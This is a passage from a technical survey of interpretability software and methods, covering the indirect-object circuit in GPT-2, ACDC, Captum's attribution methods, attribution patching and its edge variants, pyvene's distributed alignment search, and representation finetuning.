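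- For minimality, they checked that every head mattered in at least some setting. Each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar.

A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit that included them, even though it was easier to show that the simpler circuit was missing parts. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is complete. The circuit also covers only attention. The researchers left the MLPs running throughout, and the model could no longer do the task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer.

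The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%. Repeating John's name instead lowered the share to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

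### Which software the team used

Accounts differ on how the code for Wang's experiments was written, which matters for judging TransformerLens. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues list the work among experiments for which researchers wrote their own hooks and model changes. But Wang's paper links to a code repository called Easy-Transformer. Its introduction, Redwood Research's *Easy Transformer*, says the repository holds the code for all the experiments and recommends TransformerLens to anyone who wants to build on them. The TransformerLens notebook describes the code as based on an earlier version of the library, then called EasyTransformer.

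The usual credit to EasyTransformer is therefore right, but the other description has some basis, because path patching was new and the team had to write it on top of the library. The circuit is good evidence that the early design was useful for this kind of research. It is not evidence that the team could have found the circuit as easily with plain hooks, or that they needed the finished TransformerLens.

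### Searching for circuits automatically

Wang's team chose each patching experiment by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates this step. Researchers still have to pick the task, write the prompts and work out what the resulting components do.

ACDC treats the model as a graph. The nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and there is an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. The residual stream is a sum, so the input to a component $v$ is the sum of everything that earlier components have written. Cutting the edge from $w$ to $v$ means replacing $w$'s share of that sum with its output on a corrupted prompt:

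$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{\text{kept edges}} o_w(x) + \sum_{\text{cut edges}} o_w(x')$$

ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each component, it cuts the incoming edges one at a time. After each cut, it runs the model and measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the full model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the cut increases the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays cut; otherwise, ACDC restores it. The remaining edges form the circuit.

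Testing a single connection between heads requires finer access than patching a head's output. All the heads in a layer normally read the same vector, so changing it for one of GPT-2 small's 12 heads also changes it for the other 11, and for the queries, keys and values alike. In the indirect-object circuit, however, the S-inhibition heads affect the name mover heads mainly by changing those heads' queries. Cutting only that connection requires a separate copy of the input for each head's query, key and value, or 36 copies per layer. It also requires access to each head's output before the model adds the outputs together. TransformerLens has settings for both, which are off by default because the copies use a lot of memory.

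On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next two digits should be greater than 17, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and ACDC recovered all five types of component in their circuit. But it missed many of the circuit's individual edges, which number 262 in the version Conmy and colleagues used for comparison.

On the indirect-object task, an eight-minute ACDC run on one A100 GPU found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang's team had reported. These nine were enough to do the task, but the run missed the negative name movers, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) overstates the result when it credits ACDC with recovering the complete circuit. With a much lower threshold, ACDC found the negative name movers, along with many heads that Wang's team had not reported. Some larger searches took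 several hours.

The results also depended heavily on the settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well several methods recovered the edges of known circuits, with 1 for perfect recovery and 0.5 for guessing. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.869, ahead of two methods they had adapted from earlier work, at 0.823 and 0.789. When they used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC fell to 0.589 and one of the other two methods rose to 0.836. They also tested a tiny transformer compiled from a program for reversing lists, so they knew the correct circuit. ACDC recovered it perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but scored 0.2 when it used activations from corrupted inputs. The manual circuits for the GPT-2 tasks are less certain and probably contain mistakes, so an edge that counts as an error may belong in the circuit.

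### What the same work would have cost with plain hooks

Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 would have been awkward but usable for Wang's experiments. One module, `c_attn`, outputs the queries, keys and values of all heads as a single vector of 2,304 numbers, and a hook can change the 64 that belong to one head's query. A pre-hook on the next matrix, `c_proj`, reaches the separate head outputs. The Transformers library can also return the attention patterns. Path patching needs many such hooks at once, but no other kind of access. A skilled programmer could probably have written and tested the necessary helpers in a week or two, a small part of a project with so many experiments. The bigger problem would have come later, because anyone repeating the work on a model with a different layout would have had to rewrite the helpers.

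ACDC would have been harder because it needs to give each head its own input, and a hook on `c_attn` runs after the model has already multiplied one shared input by one matrix for all heads. The hook would have to discard that result and recompute the queries, keys and values. It would be simpler to copy the model's source file and rewrite the attention layer, which would take perhaps a few weeks for one model and amount to building a small part of HookedTransformer.

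TransformerLens didn't originally support editing single connections either. Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak used the library to find a circuit for completing Python documentation, and proposed 37 connections between its parts. According to Conmy and colleagues, the pair couldn't test those connections because they had no software for editing them individually. Conmy's team later tested them. The team also ran one experiment in rust_circuit, a separate tool from Redwood Research, because its TransformerLens code couldn't yet reproduce that experiment.

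Anthropic's researchers had their own proprietary tool, Garçon, for inspecting and changing large models running on a remote cluster. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, December 2021) described it as one of the core pieces of infrastructure for the company's interpretability research. Nanda took the idea of hook points from Garçon's "ProbePoints". Garçon let users run any code they liked, which would have made sharing a copy of the model unsafe, so each user needed a separate one. TransformerLens let researchers work in the same way with small models on their own machines, but it did not reproduce the remote cluster.

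Redwood Research, which also built its own tools, would probably have found the indirect-object circuit without EasyTransformer, though somewhat later. The library probably made more difference outside such organisations. In a tutorial from the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, StefanHex promised that readers could get up to speed on practical circuit research in a weekend using TransformerLens. That promise would be hard to make if readers first had to learn the layout of `c_attn`. Still, many of the early results came from people close to the library. Nanda is an author of five of the eight research projects listed in a TransformerLens gallery, and he would surely have done some of them with whatever tool he had.

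### Circuit discovery since then

Researchers now use the indirect-object circuit mainly as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses sparse features (activation patterns that often have a recognisable meaning) to study the prompts on which GPT-2 small fails this task. It reports 79.7% accuracy, far below Wang's 99.3%, probably because it requires the right name to be the model's top prediction, not just more likely than the other name.

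Researchers also test AI agents on circuit analysis, but an agent that rediscovers a famous circuit may be remembering it. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit in detail, down to individual head numbers, and refers to TransformerLens tutorials, though it wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic.

The main change in method has been to trace features instead of attention heads. Anthropic (2025) published a method for tracing how features influence each other on a single prompt. It replaces the model's MLPs with networks that imitate them using a small number of active features, and holds the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales at their values for that prompt. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so the software can calculate it from gradients without a separate patched run for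 each connection. The resulting attribution graph shows which features contributed to the answer. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the original method can't explain why a head attended to one name and not another, which was the central question in Wang's circuit.

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote an open-source version called circuit-tracer. Anthropic released it in 2025 with a viewer on Neuronpedia, where users can draw and share graphs for open models. They can also change a feature's value to test whether the graph predicts the effect. Its published examples include multi-step reasoning in Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, according to a summary on daily.dev.

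Circuit-tracer runs on TransformerLens, and its developers later added nnsight as an alternative. Its modified model extends TransformerLens's HookedTransformer, which already has hook points for the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales that the method needs to hold fixed. Anthropic had already developed the method on its own models, so the discovery didn't depend on TransformerLens, but using the library meant that two fellows didn't have to build a new set of hooks before sharing the method.

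## Captum and language models

Captum comes from an older line of research than circuit-finding. It was built mainly to measure how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Researchers in the two traditions have arrived at nearly the same formula, but circuit researchers seldom use Captum.

### What Captum scores

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sort its attribution methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores input features, such as pixels or words. Layer attribution scores the activations in a chosen layer, and neuron attribution scores input features by their effect on a single neuron.

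The simplest method, feature ablation, replaces one feature with a neutral value, called the baseline, and measures how much the output changes. Kokhlikyan and colleagues describe the baseline as a way to express the absence of a feature, and give a black image as a common choice.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, uses gradients instead. For a model $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $b$, the score of feature $i$ is

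$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The method averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature between the two.

In the one-input model $f(x) = x - x^2/4$, the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from a baseline of 0 to 2. The gradient, $1 - x/2$, is zero at $x = 2$, so anyone who looked only there would conclude that the input didn't matter. The average gradient over the whole path is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives 1, the full change in the output.

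Software approximates the integral with a sum. Five evenly spaced steps, ending at the input, give 0.8. Captum uses 50 steps by default and a more accurate approximation rule. Exact scores always add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, so Captum can report how far the sum of its approximate scores is from that value.

An input can score zero because its effects on the output cancel out. Captum's introductory example is a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons. For inputs of roughly 0.69, 0.07 and 0.87, the integrated gradients are 0, −0.22 and −5.20. The first input scores zero because it raises the output through the second neuron and lowers it by the same amount through the third. Captum can show this with neuron conductance, which measures an input's effect through one neuron and gives about +1.34 for the first input's effect through the second neuron.

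### From image classifiers to prompts

Kokhlikyan and colleagues released the first version of Captum in October 2019 and the latest, 0.9, on 17 April 2026. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* show that the library first covered inputs, then added training data and later language models.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | October 2019 | Gradient-based attribution |
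| 0.2 | March 2020 | Methods that perturb the input, more layer methods |
| 0.4 | July 2021 | Layer-wise relevance propagation, concept and robustness tools |
| 0.5 | March 2022 | TracInCP, a first method for scoring training examples |
| 0.6 | December 2022 | Stochastic gates, for selecting features and pruning networks |
| 0.7 | December 2023 | Attribution for language-model prompts |
| 0.8 | March 2025 | Influence functions, more language-model methods |
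| 0.9 | April 2026 | Captum Insights, a visualisation tool, retired |

The influence functions in Captum 0.8 estimate how the loss on a test example would change if the model were retrained with slightly less weight on one training example. They do this without retraining, by combining the gradients of the two examples with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Both of Captum's implementations keep only the Hessian's most important directions, perhaps 50 of them. One builds the whole matrix to find these directions, which is slow, and the other finds them without building it.

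The prompt tools in 0.7 address a problem specific to text. Captum's older methods perturb arrays of numbers, but changing the token "Palm" in "Palm Coast" probably produces something that isn't a city. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes how users can instead choose whole phrases as features and give each one a sensible replacement. Its example measures how parts of a prompt beginning "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer" affect a model's prediction that Dave enjoys golfing, hiking and cooking. The city contributed most to golfing, with a score of 1.08, while the name Dave scored 0.47 for golfing and −0.45 for cooking.

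The paper describes these scores as effects on probability, but a probability can't rise by 1.08. The tool's default target is the log probability, and on that scale a score of 1.08 means the city made "golfing" about three times as likely.

In these classes, the target is the text the model produces and the features are pieces of the prompt. In June 2026, Captum's page *All modules for which code is available* listed nothing named activation patching, no shared cache of activations and no sparse autoencoders. The list is incomplete, since it also leaves out the influence functions, but the release notes for versions 0.5 to 0.8 don't mention patching, a shared cache or autoencoders either.

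Captum can nevertheless do activation patching through its layer feature ablation, which replaces values in a layer with a baseline and measures the change in the output. The baseline can be any array of the right shape, so a researcher can save the layer's output on one prompt and use it as the baseline for another. By default Captum replaces each number separately, which would take 13,056 replacements for one GPT-2 small layer and a 17-token prompt. A mask that groups the numbers by token reduces this to 17.

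### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Exact patching needs a new forward pass for every activation a researcher wants to test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a shortcut he worked out with colleagues while at Anthropic. Let $a$ be an activation in the corrupted run and $a + \delta$ its value in the clean run. Let $M$ be the measure of interest, such as a logit difference, as a function of that one activation. The true effect of the patch is $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

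$$M(a+\delta) = M(a) + \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Dropping everything after the gradient term leaves

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect of every possible patch with two forward passes and one backward pass, because a single backward pass produces the gradient for every activation in the model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each token of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000.

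Integrated gradients applied to the same activation would be

$$\delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + \alpha\delta)\, d\alpha$$

Approximating this integral with a single step at the start of the path gives Nanda's formula. Attribution patching is therefore the one-step case of Captum's layer attribution. It uses a matched prompt as the baseline, where Captum's users would more often choose zeros.

In Captum, a version with five steps looks roughly like this for one GPT-2 layer:

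```python
def logit_diff(tokens):
    logits = model(tokens).logits[:, -1]
    return logits[:, mary] - logits[:, john]

lig = LayerIntegratedGradients(logit_diff, model.transformer.h[5].mlp)
scores = lig.attribute(clean_tokens, baselines=corrupted_tokens,
                       n_steps=5, method="riemann_right")
```

Captum saves the layer's output on both prompts. It then runs the model on the clean prompt, using an ordinary PyTorch hook to replace the layer's output with blends of the two saved outputs. With enough steps, the scores add up to the exact effect of patching the layer's whole output. Captum had this method years before Nanda's post, so researchers could already have used it for this purpose by passing in a corrupted prompt.

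### How wrong the estimate can be

The parabola from earlier shows how inaccurate a single step can be. Moving from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1, but the gradient at 0 predicts a change of 2 and the gradient at 2 predicts no change.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found a similar result in a small language model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as the true effects. When the researchers gradually moved some of the worst-estimated activations from clean to corrupted, the output followed a curve that flattened out, like the parabola.

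Nanda had warned that the estimate is reasonable for small activations, such as one head's output, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual-stream vector. He recommends it for finding candidates to test properly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also propose it as a filter before exact patching, and modify it to catch two kinds of important component that it misses. Misses are more serious than false alarms in a filter, because researchers run exact patching only on the components that pass and so can discover only the false alarms.

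Most of the error seems to come from the rest of the network. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the curvature of the whole downstream computation with the curvature at the patched neuron and found almost no correlation (0.04), so corrections that use only the local curvature are unlikely to work. They instead add the next Taylor term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, which can be calculated with one extra backward pass and without building $H$. For the parabola, this changes the estimate from 2 to the correct value of 1. Real networks also have higher-order terms, so for large changes they split the path into several steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models of that size.

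### Scoring the connections

Syed's team applied the shortcut to edges, the connections that ACDC tests one at a time. The input to a component $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so the effect of corrupting what $v$ receives from $u$ is approximately

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss at the *input* of $v$. Once a researcher has stored the outputs and gradients, scoring each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges takes one dot product. Edge attribution patching (EAP) keeps the edges with the largest scores.

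Although its estimates are poor, EAP recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. It only has to rank the right edges near the top, which it can do even if its scores are off by a factor of two. Syed and colleagues got even better results on the documentation task by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

Matching a known circuit turned out to be a weak test. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) checked whether the circuits could do the task by themselves, with every other edge corrupted. On sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", which GPT-2 small should continue with a plural verb, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. This was partly because EAP missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which the circuit needs to work.

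Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP was essentially the same as an older input-attribution method, gradient times input with a baseline. That method had the zero-gradient problem too, and integrated gradients was the known remedy. Their version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)$$

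In the sum, $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings. Setting $m = 1$ reduces the method to EAP, and the team used $m = 5$. Blending the embeddings also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. When the model runs on the clean prompt, its divergence from its normal predictions is zero. This is the minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks tested. On the task of naming a capital's country, they kept at least 0.2 more of the model's performance at every circuit size. On indirect object identification, both methods levelled off near 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits built from exact patching scores passed 0.8.

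Integrated gradients improve the estimates less consistently here than is usually claimed. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching, at above 0.8 on every task, and it ranked the few dozen most important edges better, but its total error was not consistently lower. Part of the reason may be that EAP-IG blends the whole prompt, so every activation changes along the path, while a patch changes only one. Captum's layer version blends only the chosen layer's output and converges on the exact effect of patching it. A similar method for circuits, which Marks and colleagues published at about the same time, blends the outputs of individual components. It is slower, and in Hanna's comparison it performed about as well as EAP-IG.

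### What a Captum user would still have to write

Captum multiplies an activation difference by the gradient at the same place in the network, whereas an edge score needs the difference at one component and the gradient at another. Captum accepts several layers at once, but its documentation rules out layers that feed into each other, which are the layers that edges connect.

A Captum user who wanted EAP would therefore have to store the output of every head and MLP on both prompts, which in most Hugging Face models means splitting the attention output by head. They would also need a separate gradient for each head's query, key and value inputs. Getting these gradients is easier than editing the inputs separately, as ACDC requires, because the user can take the gradient at each query and work back through the head's matrix and the rescaling step before it. The user would then have to compute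 the dot products for every pair, choose edges by some rule, and run the model with all the other edges corrupted. Captum would only do the gradient calculation, which PyTorch already does.

Nanda and Hanna's team both used TransformerLens, which already had names for the separate heads, a cache and a separate input for each head. Nanda's idea came out of work at Anthropic, so it did not depend on the library. The edge methods that others built on it would probably have arrived later without TransformerLens, because a small group would first have had to build most of the features listed above.

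### Inseq and Interpreto

Developers who also want to attribute a model's outputs to its inputs have built on Captum more readily. Inseq, which Gabriele Sarti and colleagues published in 2023, applies attribution to models that generate text. Each generated token is a separate prediction, so Inseq produces a table with a row of scores for each one. According to Miglani and colleagues, Inseq and a similar library, Ecco, both run on Captum's methods and mainly use gradients to score single tokens. Without Captum, their developers would have had to implement and test those methods themselves.

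Sarti also worked on *Interpreto*, a newer library that offers ten attribution methods alongside tools for finding concepts, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations. In the paper on the library, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) point out that Captum cannot discover concepts without being told what to look for. Its concept method, TCAV, starts from examples that the user supplies.

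Interpreto's concept tools wrap nnsight to split a model at a chosen layer and collect activations there. They then find patterns, or concepts, in those activations with sparse autoencoders or simpler methods. A language model can then name the concepts, and the tools use gradients to estimate how much each one affects the output. In one demonstration with a small Qwen model, 100 news articles and 20 concepts, collecting the activations and finding and naming the concepts took under three minutes on a gaming graphics card. The names included "Proper Noun Indicators", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities", and Poché's team admits that such labels can be vague and redundant. The two halves of the library do not yet connect, so a user can't find out which words activated a concept.

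### Missing functions or a different question

Captum may be little used in circuit research simply because it lacks some of the necessary functions. It offers little help to a researcher who needs edge scores. Even for whole layers, users have to find each model's module names themselves. One of its methods amounts to activation patching, but the method's name and default baseline would not suggest this use to a newcomer.

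But Captum's developers work at a company with plenty of engineers and have had years to add those functions. They added prompt attribution and influence functions instead. Interpreto is stronger evidence that the two groups want different things. It already included nnsight, which gave its developers access to nearly any activation, but they still declared circuit methods out of scope.

Attribution shows what mattered to an output but not how the model computed it, which is what circuit researchers study. In a second example from Miglani and colleagues, a model classifies a film review after seeing four sample reviews with their correct labels. All four samples lowered its confidence in the right answer, "Positive", including the one that was itself positive. That may be all a prompt writer needs to know, but a circuit researcher would want to find the heads that attend to the samples and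 work out what information they pass on.

The two questions overlap. Attribution patching also measures what mattered, but for heads and edges, and neuron conductance in Captum's toy network shows part of how the output came about. Circuit researchers first test what mattered thousands of times inside the model, then study what the important parts do. The difference in questions is probably the deeper reason they did not use Captum, because it explains which functions Captum's developers chose to write. The missing functions explain why circuit researchers did not use Captum even for the first step, which its mathematics suited well.

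## Interventions that can be saved and trained: pyvene

Circuit researchers usually find the components that matter and then work out what those components compute. The Stanford researchers behind pyvene tend to start instead by writing down an algorithm that a network might be using, then look for activations that behave like the algorithm's variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". It requires a great many interventions, some of which researchers have to train, and this explains much of pyvene's design.

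### An intervention as a configuration

In a script that uses plain hooks, the layer, the token and the change to the activation are all buried in code. Another researcher has to read the function to find out what it does. In pyvene the user describes the intervention in a Python dictionary, and the library creates the hooks. Activation patching on GPT-2 looks roughly like this:

```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig({
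    "layer": 8,
    "component": "block_output",
    "intervention_type": pv.VanillaIntervention})
patched = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

def prompt(country):
    text = f"The capital of {country} is"
    return tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt")

_, result = patched(
    base=prompt("Spain"), sources=prompt("Italy"),
    unit_locations={"sources->base": 3})
patched.save("capital_patch")
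```

The component `block_output` is the output of a whole layer, so this intervention acts on the residual stream. `VanillaIntervention` replaces the activation with a new value, and other types add a vector, set the activation to zero or only record it. The base is the prompt whose run the user wants to change, and the source is the prompt that supplies the new value. When the user calls `patched`, pyvene runs the model on both prompts and copies the vector at token 3 from the source run to the base run.

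Token 3 is the name of the country, because pyvene counts from zero. Comments in the library's examples call it the third token, which could mislead a beginner.

A configuration can hold several interventions. In one example, Wu and colleagues copy "language" from "The language of Spain is" and "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is" into a run on "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" then appears among the model's five most likely next words. pyvene can also apply the interventions in sequence, so that the first changes the run from which the second takes its value.

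The last line of the code saves the intervention, and with one more option it uploads it to Hugging Face for others to download. The saved configuration doesn't include the prompts or the token position, which the user supplies when calling the model, so a colleague who loads the file also needs to know those. Users can also write an intervention as an ordinary Python function, but saving and loading work only with the library's supported types, according to *Introduction to pyvene* (Wu, 2024).

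Saving an intervention this simple is of little use, since a colleague could retype it in a minute. Saving is more useful when the intervention contains trained parameters.

### Patching one variable of an algorithm

Researchers at Stanford call activation patching an interchange intervention, and they use it to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They copy a value from one run into another, in both the algorithm and the network. If the network works like the algorithm, the two should give the same answer after every intervention. The share of interventions after which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA.

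A toy network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how this can go wrong. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The model outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The hypothesised algorithm stores the two inputs in separate variables, then checks whether both are 1.

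Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying the first variable from the source into the base changes the algorithm's output to "true". The network's two neurons have the values (−0.34, 0.94) for the base and (0.60, 1.28) for the source. Copying the first neuron's value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". A researcher who tested only single neurons would conclude that the network doesn't use this algorithm.

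In fact, each neuron holds a mixture of the two inputs. The first input lies along a direction that runs diagonally between the neurons, and a distributed interchange intervention copies only the part of the activation along that direction:

$$\text{DII}(b, s) = b + R^{\top}(Rs - Rb)$$

Here $b$ and $s$ are the activations for the base and the source. The rows of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace the researcher wants to swap. In the toy network, $R$ is the single row (0.94, 0.34). Then $Rb = 0$ and $Rs = 1$, which are the values of the first input in the two runs. The intervention therefore adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base activation, giving (0.60, 1.28). Its coordinates sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

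### Learning the direction

In a real network, nobody knows $R$ in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in the same paper, learns it by gradient descent. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm supplies the answer that the network should give after the swap. Training adjusts $R$ to make that answer more likely, without changing the network's weights.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that they had trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match in the same way. For example, (A, A, B, B) is true because both pairs are equal, and (A, B, C, C) is false because only the second pair is equal. They guessed that the network computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for the two equality variables with an IIA of 100%. When they assigned whole groups of neurons to the variables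 instead, a brute-force search reached 60%, and the assignment closest to the one DAS had learned reached 73%. Within the subspace that DAS found for the first pair's equality, they found no separate representation of the first object (51%, about chance), so the network seemed to store the relation itself.

The results on a second task supported the hypothesis less well. A BERT language model judged whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS again reached 100% for an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But the team could split that supposed variable almost perfectly into two parts, each representing one of the words. The model had stored the two words next to each other, without a separate record of the relation between them.

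DAS can also find structure that means little. Geiger's team ran it on untrained networks that performed no better than chance. The IIA stayed low in small networks but rose once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. In a wide enough layer, the search can find a random direction that happens to produce the desired answers. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines another problem with such interventions, which is that they can push a network into states unlike those it normally reaches.

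The original method also required the researcher to choose the size of each subspace, which could mean as many as 1,024 separate searches for a layer of 1,024 neurons. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, a version that also learns the size, and applied it to the seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. The model had to say "yes" only if a price lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and it was right 85% of the time.

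The team compared four algorithms that would each solve the task perfectly. The first two check the price against one or both limits, and they reached an IIA of at least 85%. The other two measure the distance from the midpoint or treat the two limits as a single unit, and they peaked at around 72%, compared with about 60% for a random rotation. Alpaca therefore probably checks the limits. However, the learned rotation alone had 16.8 million parameters, so the lower scores of the last two algorithms are better evidence than the high scores of the first two.

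### The method came first

Geiger's team published DAS in March 2023, and Boundless DAS followed in May. Pyvene came out in March 2024, so it cannot have enabled the method. The first DAS experiments used Geiger's separate repository, and the team later repeated one of them in pyvene. DAS influenced pyvene more than the reverse. Wu and colleagues name the original DAS code as an example of project software that is hard to extend, maintain and share, and they wrote pyvene to replace code of that kind.

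DAS also doesn't need much special software. A PyTorch hook can return the result of the formula above with $R$ as a trainable parameter, and PyTorch already has a tool for keeping the rows of a matrix perpendicular during training. Someone who knew the method could probably write the hook in an afternoon. Building pairs of inputs with the right answers for each swap would take longer, and pyvene leaves most of that to the user.

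In pyvene, changing the intervention type in the configuration above to `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention` and specifying the size of the subspace turns ordinary patching into a DAS experiment. Other intervention types provide the original DAS method and Boundless DAS. Researchers outside Stanford therefore have much less unfamiliar code to deal with and fewer chances to make mistakes.

### The two case studies

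Wu's team demonstrated the library with two studies. In the first, they repeated the causal tracing of "The Space Needle is in downtown" in GPT-2 XL. The main loop takes about 20 lines and does 1,008 patched runs, one for each combination of three component types, 48 layers and seven tokens. The resulting maps match the original ones, but the team traced only this prompt, whereas Meng's conclusions rested on an average over 1,000 facts. A baukit version of the code would not be much longer.

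The second study shows pyvene's usefulness better because it involves training. Pythia-6.9B continued sentences such as "Sarah walked because" with the right pronoun every time. The names came from a list of 47 typically male and 10 typically female names. At every layer and token, the team trained both an ordinary probe and a DAS intervention limited to a single direction. The intervention succeeded if swapping the activations' components along that direction between a sentence about a man and one about a woman also switched the pronoun.

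The probes could read the gender at almost every site, but at most of those sites DAS found no control over the pronoun. Researchers could have made this comparison with plain hooks. In pyvene, the probes and DAS use the same model wrapper, and researchers switch between them by changing the intervention type.

### From explaining a model to finetuning it

If a trained intervention can make a model answer as an algorithm would, a similar intervention might improve the model's performance on a task. *ReFT* (2024), which appeared a month after pyvene, develops this idea into a method called representation finetuning. Its companion package, pyreft, is built on pyvene.

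The usual way to finetune a large model cheaply is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. ReFT leaves all the weights alone and trains an edit to the activations. The main version, LoReFT, changes an activation $h$ to

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

This is the DAS formula, except that LoReFT computes the new value for the subspace from the activation itself, using the learned function $Wh + b$, instead of taking $Rs$ from a run on another prompt. Training adjusts $R$, $W$ and $b$ so that the model gives the right answers for the task. The edits apply only to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt.

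For activations of length $d$ and a subspace of $r$ dimensions, one edit has $2rd + r$ parameters. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $r = 8$, that is about 65,500 per layer, or 2.1 million for a 32-layer model. This is about 0.03% of seven billion parameters, the same share that *ReFT* reports for its LLaMA-7B experiments. LoRA used 0.83% in those experiments, around 27 times as much. Across all the paper's experiments, LoReFT used 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA.

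The first results were strong but uneven:

| Test | Model | LoRA | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning, eight tasks | LLaMA-7B | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| | Llama-3 8B | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| Arithmetic, four tasks | LLaMA-7B | 46.9 | 42.6 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| Instruction following, win rate against an older OpenAI model | Llama-2 7B | 81.5 | 85.6 |
| Language understanding (GLUE) | RoBERTa-base | 84.7 | 84.2 |
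| | RoBERTa-large | 88.1 | 88.2 |

All the figures are percentages. ReFT's lead on commonsense reasoning is smaller over DoRA, an improved form of LoRA, which scored 78.1 on LLaMA-7B and 85.2 on Llama-3 8B. Most of the LoRA and DoRA figures come from earlier papers, so the methods were not all tuned the same way. This may have helped LoRA, since many earlier papers tuned their settings on the test data, while ReFT was tuned on separate data.

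On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLaMA-7B scored 26.0% with LoReFT and 37.5% with LoRA. LoReFT may be weak at arithmetic because the model has to write out its reasoning before it answers, and an edit to the prompt probably loses influence as the text grows longer.

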